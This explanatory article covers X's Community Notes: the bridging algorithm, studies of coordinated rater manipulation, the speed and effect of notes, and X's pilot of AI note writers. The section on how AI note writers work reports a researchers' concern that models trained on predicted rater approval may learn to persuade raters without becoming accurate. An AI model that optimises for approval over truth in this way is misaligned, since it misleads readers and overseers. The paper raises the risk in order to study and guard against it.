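# Community Notes on X under Elon Musk, including notes written by AI

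## From Birdwatch to Community Notes, and how the algorithm chooses notes

Community Notes lets volunteers add short corrections or missing context to misleading posts on the social network X, formerly Twitter. The volunteers, whom X calls contributors, write and rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, made the system the company's main answer to misinformation. Other large platforms have since copied it, and in 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes alongside people.

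### From a pilot to X's main answer to misinformation

Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch on January 25, 2021. The pilot, in the United States, had room for about 1,000 users (Dwoskin, 2021, *Twitter’s Birdwatch pilot is an experiment in using crowdsourcing to police misinformation*). Keith Coleman, the Twitter vice president who announced it, wrote that the company hoped eventually to show notes to all users "when there is consensus from a broad and diverse set of contributors" (Inquirer Technology, *Twitter unveils 'community-driven' effort to fight misinformation*). After 45 weeks, about 2,500 people had written about 15,000 notes, according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff explained how the system picks its notes.

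Musk renamed Birdwatch Community Notes soon after he took over Twitter. He wrote that it had great potential to make information on the site more accurate, and opened it to readers around the world before the end of 2022. At the same time, he laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. X says on its help page that its teams cannot edit notes and that a note does not by itself lead the company to label or remove a post. A post's author who objects to a note can ask for another review.

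In October 2023 Musk announced that a post corrected by a note would earn its author no share of advertising revenue (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods*). He said the aim was to "maximise the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism". The News Minute's *X posts with misinformation ineligible for revenue share* also reported his assurance that any attempt to weaponize notes against someone's income would be immediately obvious.

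X has also given ordinary users a button for requesting a note. *Request a Note* (2026), a study of 98,685 requested posts, found that contributors favored the more misleading posts and neglected much of the political content that requesters cared about.

On July 8, 2026, Musk said that X would send a chat message to anyone who had interacted with a post that a note later corrected. He gave no release date, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive* (2026). By the start of August, the news site Akhbaar24 had reported in *"إكس" تنبّه عند التفاعل مع المنشورات المزيفة* that the messages had begun. Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X had already been sending notifications to the same people since 2023, though a notification is easier to overlook than a message and goes out only once a note has been visible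 for 24 hours.

Meta ended its US fact-checking program in 2025 and adopted community notes across its apps. TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025). Google has brought a similar system to YouTube. Since December 2023, the European Commission has been examining whether Community Notes works well enough against manipulation. It fined X 120 million euros on other grounds in December 2025 but left that question open.

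### What happens to a note

A contributor who sees a misleading post writes a note, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source, and answers a few multiple-choice questions about what is wrong with the post. The note then has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only other contributors can see it.

Other contributors then rate the note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the pilot, most of them came across notes while using Twitter normally. This skews the pool of raters slightly, because an author's followers are more likely to see, and so to rate, notes on that author's posts. X now also asks for ratings through notifications and a feed titled "Needs Your Help".

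Once a note has at least five ratings, the algorithm can give it a helpfulness score. A note that scores about 0.40 or more gets Helpful status and appears under the post for everyone. A note with a clearly negative score gets Not Helpful status (Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold at −0.08). A note that scores in between still needs more ratings. The software recalculates the score as ratings come in, so a displayed note can disappear, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) documented. After two weeks, X locks the note's status.

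Most notes never leave the waiting state. Of the 1.85 million notes proposed by late January 2025, 7.9 percent had Helpful status, 4.0 percent had Not Helpful status and 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. These figures come from *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and four members of X's Community Notes team.

### The bridging algorithm

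At first, Birdwatch simply counted votes and approved a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful". But a large or well-organized group could get any note it liked approved, and contributors tend to seek out notes from the other political side and mark them down. Twitter's staff therefore replaced the count with a scoring method that gives less weight to support from people who would be expected to like the note anyway. Researchers call this kind of method a bridging algorithm.

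It works by predicting each rating. For a contributor u and a note n,

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The symbol μ stands for how readily contributors in general rate notes helpful, and is about 0.17 on X's data. The term i_u is the leniency of this particular contributor, positive for someone who likes most notes and negative for a harsh judge. The rater factor, f_u, represents the contributor's viewpoint as a position on the main line of disagreement among contributors, and f_n places the note on the same line. The predicted rating goes up if the two factors have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down if the signs differ. The helpfulness score that has to reach 0.40 is i_n, the part of a note's ratings that neither leniency nor viewpoint accounts for.

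In an invented example, μ is 0.2, every contributor is neither lenient nor harsh (i_u = 0), and one camp is at +0.8 and the other at −0.8. X shows a note with a helpfulness score of 0.45 and a factor of 0. The note's viewpoint term is zero, so its predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 for both camps.

Now take a note with a helpfulness score of 0.15 and a factor of 0.5. For the camp at +0.8 the prediction is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.75, so these people like it better than they liked the other note. For the camp at −0.8 it is 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.05, about as low as a rating can go. X does not show this note, and a thousand more enthusiasts from the first camp would not change that. (It would fail on another count too, since X also requires the note's factor to lie strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.)

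The algorithm uses matrix factorization, which the Netflix Prize competition made famous as a way to predict which films a viewer will enjoy. A film service uses the viewpoint term to match films to each viewer's taste, whereas Community Notes estimates it in order to exclude its effect when scoring notes.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody tells the algorithm which contributors are on the left or the right. It starts with a very incomplete table of who gave which rating to which note, and it looks for the values of all the parameters together that minimize

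the sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the prediction error. The rest is a set of penalties that keep each parameter near zero unless moving it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. The penalty on the intercepts (μ and the terms that begin with i) is five times as heavy as the penalty on the factors, and this difference produces most of the bridging.

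For example, suppose only contributors at +0.8 have rated a note, and their ratings run 0.4 above what μ and leniency predict. A helpfulness score of 0.4 would account for the surplus, but so would a note factor of 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.4. Both fit the ratings equally well, so the choice depends on the penalties. The penalty would be 0.15 × 0.4², or 0.024, for the helpfulness score, and only 0.03 × 0.5², or 0.0075, for the factor. The total penalty is lowest when the surplus is split, with about 0.30 attributed to viewpoint and about 0.10 to the helpfulness score. With equal penalties, the helpfulness score would have received about 0.24.

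The model therefore attributes agreement to shared viewpoint first, wherever shared viewpoint could explain it. If contributors at −0.8 also rate the note helpful, shared viewpoint can't explain the agreement, because any note factor that raises the predicted rating for one camp lowers it for the other by the same amount. The model can raise both predictions only by increasing the note's intercept, i_n.

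The penalties also explain why notes with few ratings score low. Selvam and colleagues specify that, in X's working version, the size of the penalty depends on the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset. The penalty therefore has the same weight for a note with six ratings as for one with six hundred, whereas the prediction error grows with every rating. Suppose the average is 60 and a note has only Helpful ratings, half from each camp. If μ stays at 0.2 and leniency at zero, the best-fitting helpfulness score for N ratings is 0.8 × N / (N + 9), where 9 is 0.15 × 60. The note would score 0.32 with six ratings, which is too low for it to appear, and 0.46 with twelve, which is high enough.

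This is deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues wrote that they cared more about keeping bad notes off the platform than about showing every good one, because of the risk to the community and the company's reputation.

They also represented viewpoint with a single number. Adding a second factor barely improved predictions on the small early dataset, reducing the error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073. X still uses one factor, although the pool of contributors has grown enormously since then. Selvam and colleagues explain that a single factor usually captures political orientation, and that with more factors the algorithm might start to reward agreement between other groups, such as people who enjoy jokes in notes and people who do not.

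The 2022 version ran the whole calculation twice. After the first run, it compared each contributor's early ratings with the provisional results and excluded raters who had matched them less than 66 percent of the time. It also excluded raters who had written poor notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings before the second, final run.

### Agreement and truth

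The formula scores a note by agreement among people who usually disagree, and none of its terms measure factual accuracy. The system depends on the hope that such people will rarely agree on a note unless it is sound.

Some evidence for this comes from an experiment in December 2021, when Twitter showed misleading tweets to 7,387 users, some with a note and some without. People who saw a note picked by the bridging algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note, while notes picked by the old 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent. Republicans in particular found the bridged notes more helpful, by about ten percentage points, compared with about three for Democrats. The advantage over vote counting may be smaller than those figures suggest, because bridged notes reduced agreement by only 26 percent in a larger survey in April 2022,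 which did not repeat the comparison with the old rule. Lower agreement also doesn't prove that the notes were right, although Twitter's staff did select tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading.

Agreement among raters is an imperfect guide to a note's accuracy. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026, posts spread on X claiming that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update, which was false and which anyone could check. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct the claim, but raters did not reach agreement on any of them (DiResta, 2026, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*). When a factual question becomes a test of loyalty, raters split over the correction as they split over the claim, and the algorithm treats an accurate note as partisan.

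Notes can also be wrong. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken note about footage of the No Kings protest of October 2025, which set off accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC. The algorithm was not really at fault. People had shared a screenshot of the note before contributors finished rating it, so the false claim spread without the status a note is supposed to have before the public sees it.

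### Musk's charge of gaming

In February 2025 Musk, until then the system's most prominent champion, wrote on X that governments and legacy media were increasingly gaming Community Notes and that he was working to fix it. He gave no evidence in the post. At the time, notes were disputing claims he had endorsed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had little support at home. Two later studies at least indicate how vulnerable the algorithm is to gaming. Both use X's version, since X publishes its scoring code and ratings.

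Truong and colleagues looked mainly at whether dishonest raters could suppress good notes. Nobody can tell honest ratings from dishonest ones in real data, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters whose quality and viewpoints they set themselves. They spread about 1.8 million ratings over the notes in the same uneven pattern as on X, then ran the algorithm on them.

They found that the algorithm withholds many helpful notes even when every rater is honest. In a small trial where everyone rated every note, it withheld only 1.3 percent of the truly helpful ones. With realistic, incomplete ratings, it withheld around 40 percent or more, and the share passed 80 percent when raters differed widely in leniency.

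The researchers then made some of the raters dishonest. When these raters marked down good notes in general, without coordinating, the system broke down once they made up about 12 percent of all raters. When they targeted only good notes of one political leaning, about 20 percent was enough to keep practically all such notes from appearing, while notes of the opposite leaning appeared as before. The system was more vulnerable when honest raters were polarized or rated mostly one side's notes, and in the least favorable combination 5 percent was enough. The filter for unreliable raters did not prevent this because it is based on whether raters match the consensus, which a large enough minority can shift.

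These percentages may not carry over directly to X. The data from June 2025 contain about 1.15 million raters, so even 5 percent would mean nearly 58,000 accounts rating with the same aim, although the number would be much smaller among the contributors of a small country. The simulated raters differ along only one dimension, while real contributors' ratings also reflect differences of race, age and class, as the researchers acknowledge. The simulation tests the core model with its filter on raters, but does not reproduce the other defenses X has built around it, some of which use information about ratings that such a simulation does not contain.

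Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a coordinated group could push poor notes onto the platform. They took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to cross the 0.40 threshold. Fewer than ten well-chosen ratings would have lifted up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over it. The figure was at most 1 percent for notes in the bottom quarter and zero for those already at the Not Helpful level. Among all notes below the threshold, it was between 27 and 32 percent, but many of those were just under the line and some were presumably decent notes that lacked ratings, so the below-median figure is a better guide to the harm.

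All of this concerns only the core model. X's own staff respond in the same paper that the live system has more layers. It looks for groups of accounts whose ratings are suspiciously alike. It also checks whether a note would still pass without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint divide. In response to the study, X added another check, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X had solicited and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. This gives a group that rates a note uninvited much less influence. A poor note that does reach the public also attracts new ratings, which may take it down again.

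These defenses sound sensible, and outsiders can examine the new one because X released it as part of its open code. However, neither study searched the real ratings for a campaign by a government or a news organization, and neither supports Musk's specific accusation. Selvam and colleagues also concede that some of the measures that make manipulation harder delay good notes.

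## Speed, coverage and effect of notes, including on AI-generated media

Most notes are not shown on posts because X is cautious about showing bad ones. Contributors wrote 1.87 million notes between January 2024 and June 1, 2026. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) found that 9.4 percent of them had Helpful status and 87.1 percent still needed more ratings. The Helpful share has mostly been falling since May 2024.

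### Which posts get a note

These percentages make the system look somewhat worse than it is because they count notes rather than posts. In 17.6 percent of human-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, the writer argued that a post was not misleading, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). X never displays such notes. One account that looks automated had submitted more than 43,000 notes about crypto scams by March 2025, and only 3.1 percent of them went public, according to a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reported in Chopra's *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published* (2025).

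Contributors often write several notes about the same post. For *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) collected 237,180 English posts with at least one proposed note. About 15 percent of these posts had a note on public display.

Many notes fail because few people rate them. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to reach Helpful status, since the scoring formula keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low. In June 2026, 54 percent of notes with Needs More Ratings status had fewer than ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Community Notes team. The team points out that contributors are free to write notes on posts few people see and to ignore notes they don't like.

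The other 46 percent had ten or more ratings, but the raters still did not agree. Some had dozens of ratings, mostly favorable, but the support came from one political side.

The shortage also has a lot to do with the uneven distribution of ratings. The R Street Institute analyzed 35.5 million ratings and 423,915 notes, an average of about 84 ratings per note. However, a minority of notes on prominent posts receives most of the ratings.

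The supply of volunteers is not secure either. About 605,000 people rate or write at least one note in a month, and about 40,000 of them write. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 percent were still writing a year later, compared with 31 percent of those who started in the second half of 2024. To test whether people give up because nobody sees their work, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with newcomers whose first note fell just short. They found no clear sign that getting published made people more likely to write again.

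Notes on X cover few of the falsehoods that professional fact-checkers care about, though coverage is higher than on Meta's platforms. The news site Indicator looked for notes under posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It found them on 20.5 percent of the posts on X and 3.0 percent of those on Instagram. Because AFP's journalists chose the posts, these figures do not estimate coverage of misleading posts in general. The sample probably leans toward disputed claims about politics and health, on which raters find it hardest to agree.

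Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found similar gaps during crises. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in the fall of 2024. Only 10 percent of the posts had a public note. The researchers also collected 50 posts that misidentified the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and just over 20 percent of those had one.

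Posts lacked public notes for different reasons. Half of the hurricane posts without a public note had at least one proposed note that raters had not approved. Among the posts about the gunman, the share was under 15 percent, so in most cases nobody had proposed a note. For the 2024 US elections, the researchers reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most ratings. They judged 11 of them accurate and necessary, but X had published only two despite the many ratings.

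### Notes that disappear

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai and colleagues tracked 43,782 notes that had appeared under posts between late 2022 and mid-2024. They found that 30.2 percent later lost Helpful status and were no longer shown.

Notes attract new raters once they are displayed publicly. The pace of ratings rose by 39 percent after display, with a 90 percent rise for notes that later disappeared and a 17 percent rise for those that stayed. Most of the new ratings were favorable, even for the notes that disappeared. But contributors whose past ratings were opposed to the note author's rated the note more negatively once it was visible. They supplied only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display, but the bridging algorithm can let a few opponents cancel out many supporters.

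The researchers then ran the algorithm again without these opponents' ratings, and scores rose most for the notes that had vanished. They conclude that notes vanish more because of polarized rating than because of poor quality. The rerun can't establish this by itself, because removing critics' ratings raises a note's score whether the critics are prejudiced or right. The finding that opponents also turned against notes citing high-quality sources is stronger evidence. Notes were more likely to vanish if they were about health or politics, or if they appeared under posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers.

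Some of the opposition to notes is openly organized. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers asked them to vote down a note under a post claiming that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. Within an hour, the note had received a surge of Not Helpful ratings and disappeared. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, Jackson Hinkle, a commentator whose posts attract unusually many notes, made such appeals 24 times in 2024, and half of the posts no longer have a visible note. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an account called Shadow of Ezra that appealed to more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram, and the note lost Helpful status about a day later.

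It is hard to prove that the appeals caused the removals, since a note may attract opposition without them. Still, this is more concrete evidence of gaming than Musk offered when he accused governments and legacy media of it, and here the people doing it were those whose posts had been corrected.

### How long a note takes

Published figures for the delay range from six hours to two weeks, mostly because they measure different intervals.

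Before a note on a misleading post can receive a verdict, someone has to write it and enough people have to rate it. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, measured both delays for 30,791 English notes on health. The median time from the post to the first note was 10.4 hours, and the median time from that note to its first verdict (Helpful or Not Helpful) was another 7.2 hours. More than half of the typical delay therefore came before anyone had written a note.

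The R Street Institute timed only the second wait. The median was 6.0 hours for notes by AI writers and 6.3 hours for notes by people, close to the 7.2 hours for health notes. These medians exclude notes that never got a verdict, and fewer than one in seven notes got one.

De la Fuente and colleagues timed both waits together. For English posts with a visible note between March 2024 and March 2025, they found a median of 15.6 hours from the post to the note's appearance. The corresponding median in Chuai and colleagues, for posts from October 2022 to June 2024, is 18.1 hours. Adding the two medians for health notes gives 17.6 hours. (Medians of two stages need not add up to the median of the whole, but here the sum lands in the right place.)

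DDIA's figure of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022, is an average, and a few very long delays can pull an average far above the typical delay. If nine posts get a note after 12 hours and a tenth gets one after 60 days, the median delay is 12 hours but the average is about six and a half days. The real data are skewed in the same way, as the posts with a median delay of 18.1 hours have an average delay of 62.9 hours.

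Even so, an average of 14 days is puzzling. X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, so if DDIA measured the time from writing to first display, nearly every note would have had to appear just before its status locked. The average presumably includes something else, such as notes on old posts or later changes of status. The medians are a better guide to what a user of X will see.

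Delays also vary widely by event. For posts about the Israel-Hamas war that ProPublica analyzed with the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, the median delay was just over five hours in the first week of November 2023. It was 46 hours for the few hurricane posts in ISD's sample that got a note.

### What a note does to a post's spread

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) used synthetic controls to estimate how posts would have spread without their notes. They tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. They compared each post whose note went public with a weighted mix of other posts, chosen so that the mix's engagement matched the post's until the note appeared. After that, the posts with notes received 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 44.1 percent fewer likes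 than the mixes predicted. The drop in views was smaller.

Chuai and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They matched each post that had a public note with a similar post that had none, using traits such as topic, tone and the author's number of followers. Then they compared how far reposting fell in the two groups. In an invented example, posts with a note go from 100 reposts an hour to 31, while the matched posts go from 100 to 80 because posts are reposted less as they age. Without a note, the first group would also have been expected to fall to 80, so the note cut reposting by 61 percent.

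Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2 percent on average (62.0 percent in the 2024 preprint). The reduction was 36.3 percent in the first hour after a note appeared and 67.4 percent in the twelfth.

The estimates of 46 and 61 percent differ mainly because they cover different dates. For March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, the monthly estimates of Chuai and colleagues range from 45.6 to 55.2 percent. In the preprint *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimate that the effect grew from about 25 percent in each of the first two months after the US launch in October 2022 to 70.5 percent by the end of their data. Faster notes may be part of the reason, since a note has more effect when it appears early.

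Neither study is a randomized experiment. Posts on which raters agree may differ from posts on which they don't, and a news report debunking a claim could slow a post's spread at the same time as the note. But the paired posts followed almost parallel trends before the notes appeared, and a placebo test found no effect. Two methods also give similar estimates for the same months, so the effect on later reposts is probably real and large.

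The drop in engagement with posts that have notes seems to come from users' own choices, because X's published recommendation code does not demote those posts. Left-leaning and right-leaning users reduced their engagement about equally. People who had never interacted with the post's author reduced theirs by 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for those who had, which may be why notes work less well on accounts with a devoted following.

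Over a post's whole life, however, notes reduce reposts much less. Posts that eventually got a note had collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, long before the typical note arrived. If three quarters of the reposts have already happened, a 61 percent cut in the rest reduces the total by only about 15 percent. The published estimate for the first 36 hours is 14.9 percent. The researchers calculated that the reduction would have been 52.3 percent if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Notes that appeared after more than 24 hours would have made no measurable difference.

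The paper calls the 14.9 percent reduction in reposts a system-wide effect, but it covers only posts that got a public note. About one in five posts in Indicator's sample had a public note. If those posts spread as widely as the rest, reducing their reposts by 15 percent would reduce the sample's total reposts by about 3 percent.

This also explains why an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), found no significant drop in retweets or likes of misleading tweets. It compared tweets from before and after the launches of late 2022, with data up to April 2023. Notes cut later reposts by only about a quarter in the first two months after the US launch, and by about 55 percent in March 2023. If three quarters of a tweet's spread was already over, a note would prevent between 6 and 14 percent of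 the total. Most misleading tweets had no public note, so a study of total engagement could easily miss the effect.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above 0.40 with posts whose notes scored just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. The odds that the author had deleted the post were 94.3 percent higher just above 0.40. A separate study, summarized in the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, found that authors were 32 percent more likely to delete a post with a public note. Both studies find an effect, but its size is unsettled. Account suspensions did not jump at the 0.40 threshold, which fits X's statement that a note does not by itself lead to enforcement.

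### AI-generated images and video

A fake picture usually appears in many posts, and a note on one post doesn't cover the others. On May 30, 2023, Twitter began a pilot that let some contributors mark a note as being about an image rather than just one post, Social Media Today reported. To qualify, a contributor needed at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones. Software then looks for the same image elsewhere on the site and puts the note under recent and future posts that contain it. Notes on videos followed on September 5, 2023. SlashGear's *Twitter's Community Notes Are Getting A Massive Video Expansion* (2023) reports that X's announcement listed AI-generated videos among the intended uses.

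Image matching is deliberately strict. Twitter warned in guidance quoted in Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* that the software would "err on the side of precision" and miss some images that a person would see as a match. A cropped or re-edited copy may therefore appear without the note. X improved the matching after the first weeks of the Israel-Hamas war, according to ProPublica.

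Even when X matches an image correctly, the note may not belong on every post that contains it. A note that an image is AI-generated remains true wherever the image appears, but a note that a real photograph comes from an earlier war is useless under a post that already gives the right date. For media notes by AI writers, X therefore asks raters whether the note would help on every post with the same image or video, and shows it on matching posts only if they agree that it would.

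Note writers can tag a post as containing manipulated media, which gives a rough measure of how many notes concern fakes. The R Street Institute found that between September 2025 and March 2026, human writers used the tag on 13.3 percent of their notes and AI writers used it on 39.4 percent. The tag covers ordinary editing as well as AI generation, so the shares for AI-generated media alone are presumably lower.

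Notes may work better on posts with pictures or video than on plain text. In the preprint by Chuai and colleagues, notes reduced later reposts by 64.4 percent on posts with media and by 53.9 percent on posts without. The published paper is inconsistent, as the effect is smaller for posts with media in its results section but larger in its discussion. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the odds of losing Helpful status were about a quarter lower for notes on posts with media. Both comparisons include genuine photographs and footage, so the results might differ for AI-generated fakes.

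## How AI note writers work

Much of the wait for a note often comes before anyone has written one, and a language model can write one quickly. In June 2025, three members of X's Community Notes team and six academics proposed letting language models write notes alongside people, as long as only people rated them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argued that people trust notes because of who rates them, regardless of who wrote them.

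The ratings would also train the models, by a method that Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model learns to predict how contributors with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. Software combines the predicted ratings into an expected helpfulness score, and a higher score gives the note-writing model a larger reward in training. Predicted ratings let the note-writing model train on far more drafts than volunteers could read.

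A model trained this way may get better at persuading raters without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues list this risk first, and it seems the most serious. The helpfulness score measures agreement, not accuracy, so training would reward a convincing error as much as a convincing correction. One remedy they suggest is to have two AI models argue for and against a note, so that raters see its weak points before they judge it.

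Li and colleagues also worry that AI could produce more notes than contributors have time to rate, and that people might lose interest in writing, and perhaps in rating, if AI always wrote notes before they could. If the models find a bland, inoffensive style, they may never try another, so the researchers want the training to reward unfamiliar approaches as well as high scores.

### Admission

X announced a pilot of AI note writers on July 1, 2025, under the motto "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." Developers could use X's in-house model, Grok, or other companies' models, according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes* reported that X would accept the first writers later in July, but X did not admit one until September 2.

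An AI note writer is a program that uses its own X account. The account needs a verified email address and phone number and cannot belong to an existing contributor. Through X's interface, the program can fetch posts, get a score for a draft, submit or delete a note, and look up the status of its notes. According to X's developer guide, a note can have up to 280 characters and must include a link to a source. Each account may write only one note per post. Contributors who rate the note see purple text that identifies it as AI-generated.

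New writers begin in test mode, in which their notes stay hidden from the public. Miller and colleagues describe three automatic checks on a writer's 50 most recent test notes. At least 95 percent of the notes must have links that open, and at least 98 percent must get past a classifier that detects harassment and abuse. For the third check, X uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that it trained on contributors' past ratings. ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether it addresses the claim in the post without adding opinion.

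The pass marks are based on the scores of notes with Helpful status. At least 15 of the writer's 50 notes must score above the weakest fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score as low as the weakest twentieth. This is a low bar, because a new writer needs only 30 percent of notes to beat a mark that 80 percent of Helpful notes beat by definition. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, five failed on ClaimOpinion and 13 never submitted 50 notes. Miller and colleagues mention no failures over links or abuse.

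The link check tests only whether a page opens, so developers have to check for themselves that it supports the note. *World's First AI Community Note* explains how Young's bot wrote the first AI note to go public. The bot used the search service Perplexity for research and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 for the draft. Because language models often invent links, it then opened the cited page and had Claude check that the text supported the note.

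Young also added a filter against notes that deny something happened, because his bot wrote them too readily after a brief search. When a rumor spread that Donald Trump had died, the bot was supposed to write, with a link, that Reuters had reported Trump golfing on August 29, 2025, rather than call the rumor false.

Bots sometimes cannot reach the best source. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that state and local government websites frequently block bots. Reading posts on X would cost her extra, so when an election official answers a rumor there, her bot cannot use the answer until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. She approves each note before the bot submits it.

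### Where the posts come from

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers have to choose from feeds that X supplies. A post gets into a feed if users request a note on it or show their doubts indirectly, for instance by replying "@grok is this true?" X also takes into account whether a requester's earlier requests led to Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues give these figures for June 2026:

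| Feed | Posts a day | Signal required | Median age of posts | Share of all posts with a Helpful note by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

Posts first appear in the XXL feed and move into the smaller ones as more users express doubts, so the smaller feeds have a higher share of misleading posts. The XXL feed is 57 times as large as the Small feed but has only three times as many posts with a Helpful note written by a person. A post picked at random from the Small feed is therefore about 19 times as likely to have such a note.

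But requests take time to accumulate. Half of the posts in the Small feed are more than ten hours old, and by then a misleading post has usually collected most of its early reposts. The fastest tenth of posts reach the XXL feed within nine minutes and the Small feed within about two hours.

Requests are also an imperfect guide to what a bot can check. In *What X surfaces to AI Note Writers*, Mahadevan used a language model to sort the posts X had offered his bot. He found that 23.3 percent contained no factual claim, only sarcasm, vague reactions or emotion. Another 27.3 percent concerned US politics, and most of those expressed opinions that nobody could prove false.

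Every admitted writer can use the Small feed. For the Large and XL feeds, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5 percent and a Not Helpful rate of at most 10 percent. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days. Writers with that margin can also see live ratings of their notes and, according to X's guide to the interface, write notes on images and video.

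### The quota

A writer's hit rate also determines how many notes it may submit each day. X calculates the rate over the writer's last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that a writer is not penalized for covering posts that few people see.

A writer with 14 Helpful and 2 Not Helpful notes among its last 100 has a hit rate of (14 − 2) / 100, or 12 percent. For hit rates between 10 and 15 percent, the daily quota is 50 notes plus 3,000 times the excess over 10 percent, so this writer can write 50 + 3,000 × 0.02 = 110 notes a day. A hit rate of 5 percent would allow 15 notes, 10 percent 50, 15 percent 200, and 20 percent or more the maximum of 500.

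Doubling the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent multiplies the quota by ten. Mediocre writers get much smaller quotas. Among human-written notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4 percent are Helpful and 9.0 percent are Not Helpful, and subtracting the second from the first gives a hit rate of only 1.4 percent. An AI writer with that record would normally be limited to five notes a day.

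X also limits sudden growth by capping the quota at five times a writer's average daily output over the past 30 days, so the writer with the 12 percent hit rate can submit 110 notes only if it has averaged at least 22 a day. New writers get ten a day until they have submitted 20 notes. A writer's limit drops to five a day if at least three of its last five verdicts are Not Helpful, and to two if at least eight of its last ten are.

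### A post's path through the Community Writer

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, an open-source program that X's Community Notes team runs through several accounts. According to Miller and colleagues, it must pass the same tests and keep to the same quota as AI writers run by others.

Suppose someone posts an old flood photograph as if it showed today's storm, and a reader asks Grok whether the post is true. The post enters the XXL feed, and the Community Writer selects it. A small neural network called the Notable Post Model estimates whether the post will get a Helpful note from anyone. It uses the post's text and engagement, the author's following, and how notes on the author's earlier posts turned out.

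If the chances are poor, the program drops the post, which saves the cost of research and the time volunteers would have spent rating the note. Posts with few views have poor chances, even if they are false, because too few people would rate a note on them. In June 2026 the model dropped 83 percent of the posts in the XXL feed, including about a quarter of those on which people had written Helpful notes.

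The remaining posts wait in queues. The program prioritizes the smallest feeds and the most promising posts, and takes the newest post in each queue first. A backlog therefore delays older posts, where a note would do less good.

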